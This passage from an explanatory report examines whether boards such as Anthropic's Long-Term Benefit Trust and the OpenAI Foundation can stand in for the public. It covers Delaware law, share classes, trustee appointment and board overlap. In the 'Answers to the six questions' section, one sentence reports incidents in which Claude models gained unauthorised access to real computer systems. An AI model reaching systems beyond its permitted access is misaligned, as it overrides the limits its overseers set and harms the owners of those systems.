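# Can a board of trustees stand in for the public at an AI company? Trustees, public ownership, elections and citizens' assemblies compared

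## What a board would need in order to stand in for the public

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are for-profit AI companies. Each has given a small unelected body power over its directors and the job of looking after humanity's interest. At Anthropic this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees that elects a majority of the directors. A trustee holds a power or property for a purpose or for other people, and may not use it for personal gain. At OpenAI the body is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns some of its shares. Critics answer that a board chosen by insiders, or a self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors, is not the public.

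The dispute has become more pressing now that outside investors are buying in on a very large scale, and whoever speaks for the public does so alongside a great many people with a claim on profit. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced the close of its initial public offering, in which it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), it was the largest stock-market debut on record, and OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

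### What directors do, and how votes come apart from money

Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines who can do what. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Directors answer to the stockholders (the American word for shareholders), who alone have the rights to elect them, remove them and sue them for breach of duty. Anthropic listed these rights in the announcement that introduced its trust, and added that companies often pay directors in stock, so directors grow richer when the stockholders do.

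Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Judges enforce these duties with restraint. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a state guide, describes a policy of deferring to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully.

In a corporate election, unlike a political one, votes come with shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* rules, each share has one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, so a person who owns no shares has no vote. Stockholders normally elect directors at a yearly meeting. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without cause, but if the board has staggered terms, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise.

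A company can depart a long way from these defaults. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions allow several classes of shares, each with its own claims on profit and with full, limited or no voting rights. A charter may also let one class elect its own directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock but offers only Class A, which carries one vote a share, for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes two other classes, each with a single share. The Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Class T share, held by the Trust, elects and removes the majority of the directors. Neither share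 gives its holder any claim on profit, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The founders could therefore outvote an investor who bought every Class A share on any general matter, and that investor could not choose most of the board.

Start-ups already use special voting rights. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms insist on board seats and preferred shares before they invest, and often end up with most of the voting power. Those rights protect the investors' money. A share that pays nothing but elects a board majority also carries special voting rights, but for a purpose other than protecting an investment.

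### What a public benefit corporation must balance, and who may sue

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, published before the listing, says Anthropic would be the most valuable PBC in the world at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

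A duty to balance interests is looser than a duty to put one of them first, and the subchapter sets no weights for the balancing. A director satisfies the duty with any decision that is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could hold back a profitable model because it might do harm, or release the same model because the benefits seemed to outweigh the danger, and either decision would probably meet this standard. If a director fails to balance the interests but had no conflict of interest, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability, unless the charter provides otherwise.

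The people whom the company affects cannot complain to a court that the board struck the balance badly. Section 365(b) rules out any duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balance, and only if they hold enough stock:

- If the company has no shares on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of its outstanding shares.
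- If the company is listed, they must own at least 2% of its outstanding shares or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less.

Plaintiffs may pool their holdings, and they must meet the threshold on the day they sue.

For a very large company, the two thresholds are far apart. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a funding round at a valuation of $965 billion, 2% of which is about $19 billion. A $2 million holding is roughly 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. The listing therefore made the holding needed to sue nearly ten thousand times smaller, and a thousand investors with $2,000 of stock each could now bring a case together. But they would sue as stockholders, and the court would apply the lenient standard just described. For ordinary companies, Delaware's general statute on derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, sets no minimum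 holding, as Open Casebook points out. The duty that mentions the public is therefore harder to bring before a judge than the ordinary duties are.

At least once every two years, a public benefit corporation (PBC) must give its stockholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. The board sets both the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it, though a listed company's statement is unlikely to stay private once every stockholder has received it. When Anthropic introduced its trust, it acknowledged that the PBC form lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public.

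### Three meanings of "the public"

Anthropic "went public" in November 2026 and was a "public benefit" corporation long before. The word "public" refers to different people in the two phrases, and much of the argument about these boards goes wrong by confusing the two groups.

*Beneficiaries* are the people a body exists to benefit. For the Trust and the Foundation, they are humanity, including people who have never used a chatbot.

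*Owners* hold the shares, which carry a claim on profit and, depending on the share class, some votes. Anthropic (2026) gave 19 November 2026 as the date its shares would start trading on the Nasdaq exchange. From then, ordinary investors could become owners too.

A body's *principals* are the people who can instruct or dismiss it. Voters, for example, are the principals of a parliament. The term comes from the principal-agent model, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal.

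An organization's beneficiaries, its owners and the people who can dismiss its leaders can all be the same people. The residents of a town with a municipal waterworks drink the water, own the pipes through the town government, and elect the council that appoints the manager. At Anthropic the three groups barely overlap. The beneficiaries are humanity; the owners are investors, founders and staff; and the people who can dismiss directors are mainly the trustees and the founders.

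Suppose a rich doctor leaves her fortune to a free clinic and names five friends as its trustees, who fill any vacancy themselves. The clinic treats the whole town well, but the townspeople have no say in how it runs. It has no owners, and nobody can instruct the trustees or dismiss them for a bad decision. A state official may take them to court if they steal the money, but if they decide in good faith to close the maternity ward, the town has to accept it. The clinic can serve the town well without answering to it, but it would be strange for the trustees to offer to cast the town's vote at a regional meeting about a new hospital.

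### Acting for people and representing them

Critics claim that the boards at AI companies are in the position of those five trustees. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A body represents a group of people only if those people authorised it or can hold it to account.
2. Founders, company directors or the body's own members choose who sits on these boards, so the public did not authorise them.
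3. The public has no means of holding them to account.
4. Therefore these boards may act for the public, but they are not its representatives.

A body can begin without anyone's consent and become answerable later, as when an appointed town commission first has to face an election. The argument therefore needs its third step, but many versions leave it out and go straight from who chose the board to the conclusion.

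The first premise takes its terms from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Authorisation is how a representative obtains the position, for instance by winning an election. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative who fails them, typically at the next election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin groups these two as the "formalistic" view and distinguishes it from three others. A representative may resemble the represented (descriptive representation), stand for them as a symbol they accept (symbolic), or act in their interest (substantive).

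Pitkin would probably not have accepted the premise. She thought accountability was a minor strand in the literature, and she complained that the formalistic view sets no standard for conduct in office. On that view, a legislator who wins an election and then does nothing for four years represents the voters as fully as a diligent one. A defender of the trustees can therefore argue that they represent humanity in the substantive sense, because they serve its interests. Pitkin traces a similar idea to the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who thought that representatives represent interests, and that these have an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality" apart from what anybody wants. Anthropic's trust fits this description fairly well, because it is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose, whereas most trusts serve named people.

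However, interests alone cannot settle who speaks for the public. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation both act in the name of humanity, yet they could be sincere and well informed and still disagree about whether a certain kind of model is safe to release. Voters can choose between legislators who disagree in this way, but humanity has no way to choose between two boards. The first premise therefore seems right for claims to represent *people*, though a board may still serve an interest very well. The premise is hardest to apply to future generations, who can neither vote nor sue, and defenders of unelected trustees emphasize this difficulty.

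The record supports the second premise for these boards. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the company announced that the trustees would elect the later ones. OpenAI replaced most of its board in November 2023 as part of an agreement over the return of its chief executive, and the public had no part in either company's choice.

The third premise is plainly true if dismissal is the only way to hold someone to account. The political theorists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, count seven accountability mechanisms, including courts, funders, markets, peers and public reputation. By that measure the public has some hold on any famous company, since customers can leave and newspapers can embarrass it. But a customer who leaves punishes the company and may not affect the trustees at all, and reputation works only where people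 can find out what the trustees did. The premise is therefore true as a matter of degree, since the public's hold on these boards is weak and indirect.

In Jane Mansbridge's "selection model", the people being represented choose an agent who already wants what they want, so they have much less need to monitor and punish her. She remains accountable mostly by explaining what she did and why. Anthropic's board spent a year searching for thoughtful trustees of strong character, which is close to what Mansbridge describes. But the company made the selection itself, so the people the trustees act for had to trust its judgment.

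### Six questions

If people can have more or less control over a body, it is useful to find out how much they have and where it fails. This report does so with six questions, which apply equally to a board of trustees, a public fund, an elected representative and a citizens' assembly drawn by lot. The questions are the report's own; neither Pitkin nor Delaware law sets them out in this form.

Authorisation raises the question of who chooses the body, and also of what it can decide, because authorising somebody means giving them the power to act. Accountability raises the questions of who can remove the body, whom it reports to and who can enforce its duties. The principal-agent model raises the question of independence, because an agent who relies on a second master for pay or information is likely to end up serving that master.

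| Question | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The people it claims to represent, by election or by a fair lottery among them, or officials whom they elected | The founders, the company's board or the body's own sitting members |
| Who can remove it? | The same people, or an official or court acting for them, under published rules | Only its fellow members, only investors, or nobody |
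| To whom does it report? | The public, at fixed times, with reasons for what it did and what it declined to do | The company or its stockholders, or nobody |
| Who can enforce its duties? | The people affected, or a public official with a duty to act for them | Only holders of a large block of stock, or nobody |
| How independent is it? | Members have no financial stake in the company and have their own staff and access to information | The company picks, pays and briefs the members |
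| What can it decide? | It can block or require named decisions, and its decisions hold against resistance | It gives advice, or has powers that it cannot use in practice |

A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. A council elected by every citizen still cannot stop anything if it may only write letters to the chief executive. There is also a tension between removal and independence. Members will avoid unpopular decisions if voters can dismiss them next month, but they may do as they please if nobody can. A fixed term with removal for stated reasons is one way to have some of both. In the table, however, independence means independence from the company and its investors.

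It also matters whom the trustees answer to. As Anthropic first described its trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This gives stockholders a real check on the trustees, but it helps the trust's beneficiaries only where they want the same thing as the stockholders.

Reporting is easy to overlook because a body can do reasonably well on the other requirements and still fail on this one. In October 2026, before the listing, loops, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement governing the Trust was not public and that the Trust did not have to make public filings. Under those conditions, an outsider cannot judge whether the trustees have used their powers, or whether they have used them well.

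A body's formal powers to make decisions may fail the first time it uses them. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Fan and Nguyen recount that investors then pressed for his return, and nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

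## Checking Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust explained it publicly about three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Their post, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), traces the idea to the founders, who expected AI to become immensely powerful soon and acknowledged that the companies building it were not yet subject to limits. Because the lawyers worked for Anthropic, the post is better evidence of what the company intended than of how well the Trust works.

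Anthropic gave an economic argument for the design. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over their terms. But if criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients have no contract with the model's developer and no way to charge it for the harm. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than ever before, and that directors who answer only to stockholders would tend to neglect them. Directors of a public benefit corporation are already allowed to weigh the public's interests. The Trust would give some of Anthropic's directors an incentive to do so, because it could dismiss them.

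Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in extreme events rather than in ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival then reached the market first.

This is a good argument for letting somebody other than the stockholders choose directors, but it applies just as well to voters or a government as to five people the company picked.

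### The chain of appointment

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to revise the legal structure and look for trustees. Anthropic's board then chose the first five:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
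- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Since then the trustees have filled their own vacancies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, summarises the procedure set out in the final prospectus, which the company issued on 18 November 2026. The existing trustees appoint a new one by majority vote, after giving notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

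Anthropic says the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company. Consultation and advance notice don't give the company a veto, but they let it object to a candidate early, and trustees who have to work with its managers may well listen.

Two of the people who joined this way are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Robinson has left. One of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

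The trustees elect directors. On 7 October 2026, six weeks before the listing, loops set out who held each of the seven board seats. The right-hand column of the table adds who fills each seat under the rules in the final prospectus, according to Zinner.

| Director on 7 October 2026 | Who elected the director | Who fills the seat after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Holders of common stock | Stockholders in the general vote |
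| Daniela Amodei, president | Holders of common stock | Stockholders in the general vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred stock, meaning outside investors | Stockholders in the general vote |
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | The Trust |
| Vacant | The Trust, once it chooses someone | The Trust |

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had made it, so his entry relies on an inference that loops made by elimination.

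In 2023 Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. By Zinner's account, the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. It filled the last of those seats in April, when it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston reviewed the Trust's actual influence before the listing and answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether it really elected a majority.

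The Trust's majority on the board lasted less than seven weeks. Jay Kreps, who held the Trust's fourth seat, resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October. This left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. So if the board had split evenly over whether to delay a new model, Dario Amodei would have decided. For more than four months, the Trust had the legal power to elect a majority of the board, but its directors made up only half. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the empty seat.

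Even with every seat full, the Trust's majority is conditional, because one of its four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. If someone outside the Trust can withhold that approval, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own, the same number as the general vote fills, and the seventh director must be acceptable to both sides.

### Five classes of shares

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the share classes as follows.

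| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Trust's directors, with no general vote | None |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
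| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The "general vote" covers every matter the company puts to its stockholders as a body, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The founders' share carries 50.1% of this vote, and the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, however many the company issues. An investor with 1% of the Class A shares would have about 0.5% of the general vote. The founders also own Class A shares, so their total is somewhat higher than 50.1%.

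The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Citing the prospectus, Financial Express lists holdings of 241 million to 245 million Class A shares per founder, including certain stock options. Each holding is still worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can choose three of Anthropic's directors if a simple majority decides.

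The outside investors lost most from this. When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it also gave later investors a board seat to represent their views directly. Razavi held such a seat before the listing. Now the general vote fills it, and the founders can win that vote on their own.

Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, all of it Class N, so neither has a general vote. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund doesn't vote its shares either, because they are also Class N. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought more Class N in a private sale alongside the offering. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer then gets part of the Class A holders' 49.9% of the vote, which reduces the other Class A holders' share but not the founders'.

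Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from several governance requirements, including the requirement that most directors be independent. The Trust's right to elect four directors partly serves the same purpose as that requirement.

### Who can change or end the Trust

The best-known criticism of the Trust is that the stockholders could get rid of it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that stockholder supermajorities can change the Trust against the trustees' wishes. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajorities required or the agreement that governs the Trust. If a few big investors could reach the threshold, the trustees could do only what those investors would tolerate. AI Lab Watch did not claim to know that this was so, but it objected that Anthropic kept citing the Trust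 as a reason to expect safety to come before profit without ever showing that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent because the Trust was an experiment, and people rarely get experiments right on the first attempt. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and the "failsafe" was for cases in which they would not. The required supermajorities were to rise as the Trust gained seats, since the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic also declined to offer the design as a model for others until it had seen how it worked.

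Some scholars see the investors' power to end the Trust as a strength. In a paper described by Fortune (2026), they compare the two companies and judge Anthropic's structure better. In both, a body with a mission controls a public benefit corporation, and the key difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. Investors have reason to like this power, since without it they might pay less for shares or lobby to weaken the Trust in some less orderly way. But this argument is about keeping investors willing to pay for the arrangement, and it gives the people the Trust is supposed to protect no assurance that the Trust will survive a disagreement with investors.

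Some of the missing terms became public when the critic behind AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's charter, from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that amending the provisions on the Trust's shares required both a set threshold of stockholder votes and the approval of at least 75% of the board.

How well the second requirement protects the Trust depends on how many directors the Trust has elected. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors. If the Trust has filled all four of its seats, at least three of its directors would have to vote for the change, and the trustees could replace them before the vote. When the Trust had elected only one director or none, the same rule protected it far less. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concludes that the earlier concerns all stood in some form,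 and that finding nothing worse was only mildly reassuring.

Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that would let other stockholders override the Trust. It allows the Trust's Class T share to be converted into ordinary common stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes consent. The failsafe must therefore be in the trust agreement.

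Neither that agreement nor a second contract, the Voting Agreement, had been published by October 2026. The Trust appears to be a party to the Voting Agreement, which might bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Loops called on Anthropic to publish both and thought the company might do so as part of the offering.

An earlier version of the certificate suggests why such side agreements matter. It required the company to get approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred stockholders. A confidential agreement listed those matters, so outsiders could not find out what they were. Four Trust-appointed directors on a board of seven would have made up 57%, just short of the threshold even if they all agreed. The September amendment removed the rule from the certificate, but loops thought that a separate confidential agreement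 with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

The listing seems to have changed who can override the Trust. By the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, with the employees voting through their Class E shares. The number of Class E votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes.

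If thezvi is right, the critics of 2023 and 2024 were correct that others could undo the Trust, but the founders and their staff are now more of a concern than the investors. This may be reassuring, since people who have pledged their shares to charity have less to gain from a rise in the price. But the Trust is supposed to check the work of those same founders and staff. The OpenAI employees who signed the letter for Altman's return in 2023 had no vote, yet they prevailed within a week.

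The founders can lose their power if enough of them leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The whole process would take about a year and a half after the fifth founder left.

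After that, the Class A holders would have the entire general vote and would elect three directors, while the Trust would still elect four. Thezvi expects that the Trust would then in effect run Anthropic. The founders and employees would have lost the shares that let them overrule it, so the trustees would have more power than they do today. They would also still choose their own successors. Thezvi doubts that this will happen soon enough to matter, because Anthropic expects the decisive period in AI development to come well before the founders' share expires.

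### What the trustees have done

The Trust's known acts are all appointments. It has elected Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, and presumably Liddell, to the board, and it has replaced departing trustees. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced a decision on the company's managers.

Anthropic calls the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". A lack of open conflict would not show whether that description is accurate. A credible threat of dismissal may change what directors do even if it is never carried out, but there would also be no conflict if the trustees never asked for anything unwelcome. An outsider would need to know what the trustees had requested and what happened next.

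The appointments are the best evidence available. In announcing Narasimhan's appointment, Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries. That experience is relevant because a drug company must satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Liddell has been a senior executive and a White House official. None of the three made his name in AI safety, and neither did Cuéllar or Bernanke. The trustees in 2023, by contrast, included Christiano, who founded an AI safety research organisation. thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the appointments support this conclusion.

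### Answers to the six questions

**Who chooses it?** The Trust is weak on this point. Sitting trustees choose new ones, and the original trustees came from a search by Anthropic's own board. With four or five trustees in office, three votes are enough to fill a seat. As the original trustees leave, the company's direct influence on the choice shrinks, but no outsider gains any.

**Who can remove it?** The other trustees can remove a trustee after a year by declining to renew the term. Under the 2023 design, a supermajority of stockholders can strip the Trust of its powers. On thezvi's reading of the present design, the founders and employees together can do so. All of these people are insiders or investors. A government that thought the trustees negligent would have no vote and would have to pass a law.

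**To whom does it report?** As far as outsiders can tell, the Trust reports to nobody in particular. Anthropic itself now has to file regular reports with the SEC, so the public will learn who the directors are and how the company describes the Trust. Those filings are useful, but they are the company's account of the body that oversees it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Such incidents are fairly close to what the Trust was created to guard against, but the trustees publish no regular report that would show what they asked the company afterwards.

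**Who can enforce its duties?** The Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no named beneficiaries who could sue. The trust agreement lets two parties enforce it: the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This power probably matters only if the trustees break the agreement's own rules, so it is unlikely to give investors much wider control over them, and someone needs to be able to take trustees to court for breaking those rules. But the company is a poor enforcer for a body meant to restrain it, and a trustee who neglected humanity but kept Anthropic satisfied would have little reason to fear a lawsuit from either party.

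**How independent is it?** The Trust does best on this question. Its financial independence is fairly strong, because its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, while each founder holds about $20 billion of its stock. A trustee who voted to replace directors over an unsafe product launch would not lose a fortune if the share price then fell by half. The Trust's independence is uncertain in other respects. Trustees need information to judge independently, and they get much of it from the company. The unpublished Voting Agreement may also limit them.

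The Trust formally decides who holds four of the seven board seats, but it has no veto over the company's actions. Under the charter that loops read, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, but the trustees can then act only through the directors.

Suppose Anthropic gives notice of such a transfer and the trustees think it dangerous. They can try to persuade the directors they elected. If that fails, they can dismiss those directors and elect others who will vote against the transfer. Four votes out of seven would stop it, but one of the four seats needs the additional approval. Without that approval, three new directors face the three elected by the general vote, whom the founders can choose. The founders could also seek the employees' support to overrule the Trust. All of this takes time, and the trustees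 would have to finish before the company handed over the model.

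## Checking the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic's trustees can stop a dangerous step only through the directors they elect, whereas a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release directly. The Foundation also appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, while Anthropic's Trust elects four of seven. But nine of the eleven people who hold the Foundation's powers also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

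OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control, while the nonprofit made grants for health care, education and science. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed the company. The nonprofit stayed in control, and the present structure took effect on 28 October 2025.

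### The shares that control and the shares that pay

The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N shares, which carry the power to choose the company's board, unlike Anthropic's Class N shares, which have almost no vote. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's agreement with OpenAI, only the Foundation can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation has these powers as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up the shares.

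Other stockholders can remove directors as well. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the company's charter lets stockholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the stock at the closing. If every share counts equally, the other holders would have needed about 90% of their own shares to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. They would need a smaller percentage if the Foundation's stake fell, but the Foundation would still appoint the replacements.

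The 26% consists of ordinary shares, separate from the Foundation's Class N shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued them at about $130 billion at the closing, when Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that mark, the more shares the Foundation gets.

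The stake has grown in value since then. A tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) lists $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant, at the end of 2025. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation, but the Foundation's percentage is probably lower now because selling new shares dilutes existing holders.

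Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution, which could bias decisions about releasing models. The closing price valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the warrant rewards growth beyond roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a share price in 2040. The temptation is more serious for a decision that might make OpenAI lose its lead over its rivals. In that case, the Foundation's ordinary shares, worth well over $100 billion, would give it reason to hesitate even without the warrant.

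The Foundation has spent little of this wealth so far. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their stock. By September, it had not made clear whether its own contribution would come from the Foundation's holding.

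### Nine people on two boards

OpenAI named eight Foundation directors before the summer of 2026: Bret Taylor (who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July. That raised the number of people on both boards from seven to nine.

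The agreement with California required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. No existing director did so. Instead, on 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced a new director, Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first five trustees. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a member of both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer at the company.

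Delaware had asked only for two directors without a seat on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly meets that condition. It fits California's wording less well, because he was not a director when the parties signed, although he was by the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that OpenAI complied and calls the appointment the "bare minimum". A transfer would have taken one person off the company's board, whereas the appointment left nine people on both boards.

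OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings learn about problems early, while a separate board might hear of them only after the decision. Two boards with different members could also give managers conflicting instructions. On safety and security, the two boards' duties don't conflict, because OpenAI's charter forbids the company's directors from considering stockholders' profits in those decisions.

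Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and dismiss directors is worth little if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss one of the company's directors, it would need six votes, and at least four would have to come from that director's colleagues on the company's board. Outside safety, the nine directors' duties to the Foundation and to the company also differ. The two organizations have to agree on how much staff and technology the Foundation gets, and a sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage. On such questions, the same nine people act for both sides. The attorneys general required them to take yearly training in their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

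The critics have the stronger argument. Observers hear what the voting directors hear, so the Foundation's directors can get the information they need without having a vote on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano already attend as observers. OpenAI could give the other Foundation directors the same role and appoint different people to the company's board.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and counts a majority of the directors as entangled with OpenAI's business in some way. The attorneys general required most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Altman's case is less obvious because he took no equity in OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he now regrets that decision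 and that his wealth comes largely from other investments. As chief executive, he still has a strong interest in the company's success, and he votes on the board that supervises him.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

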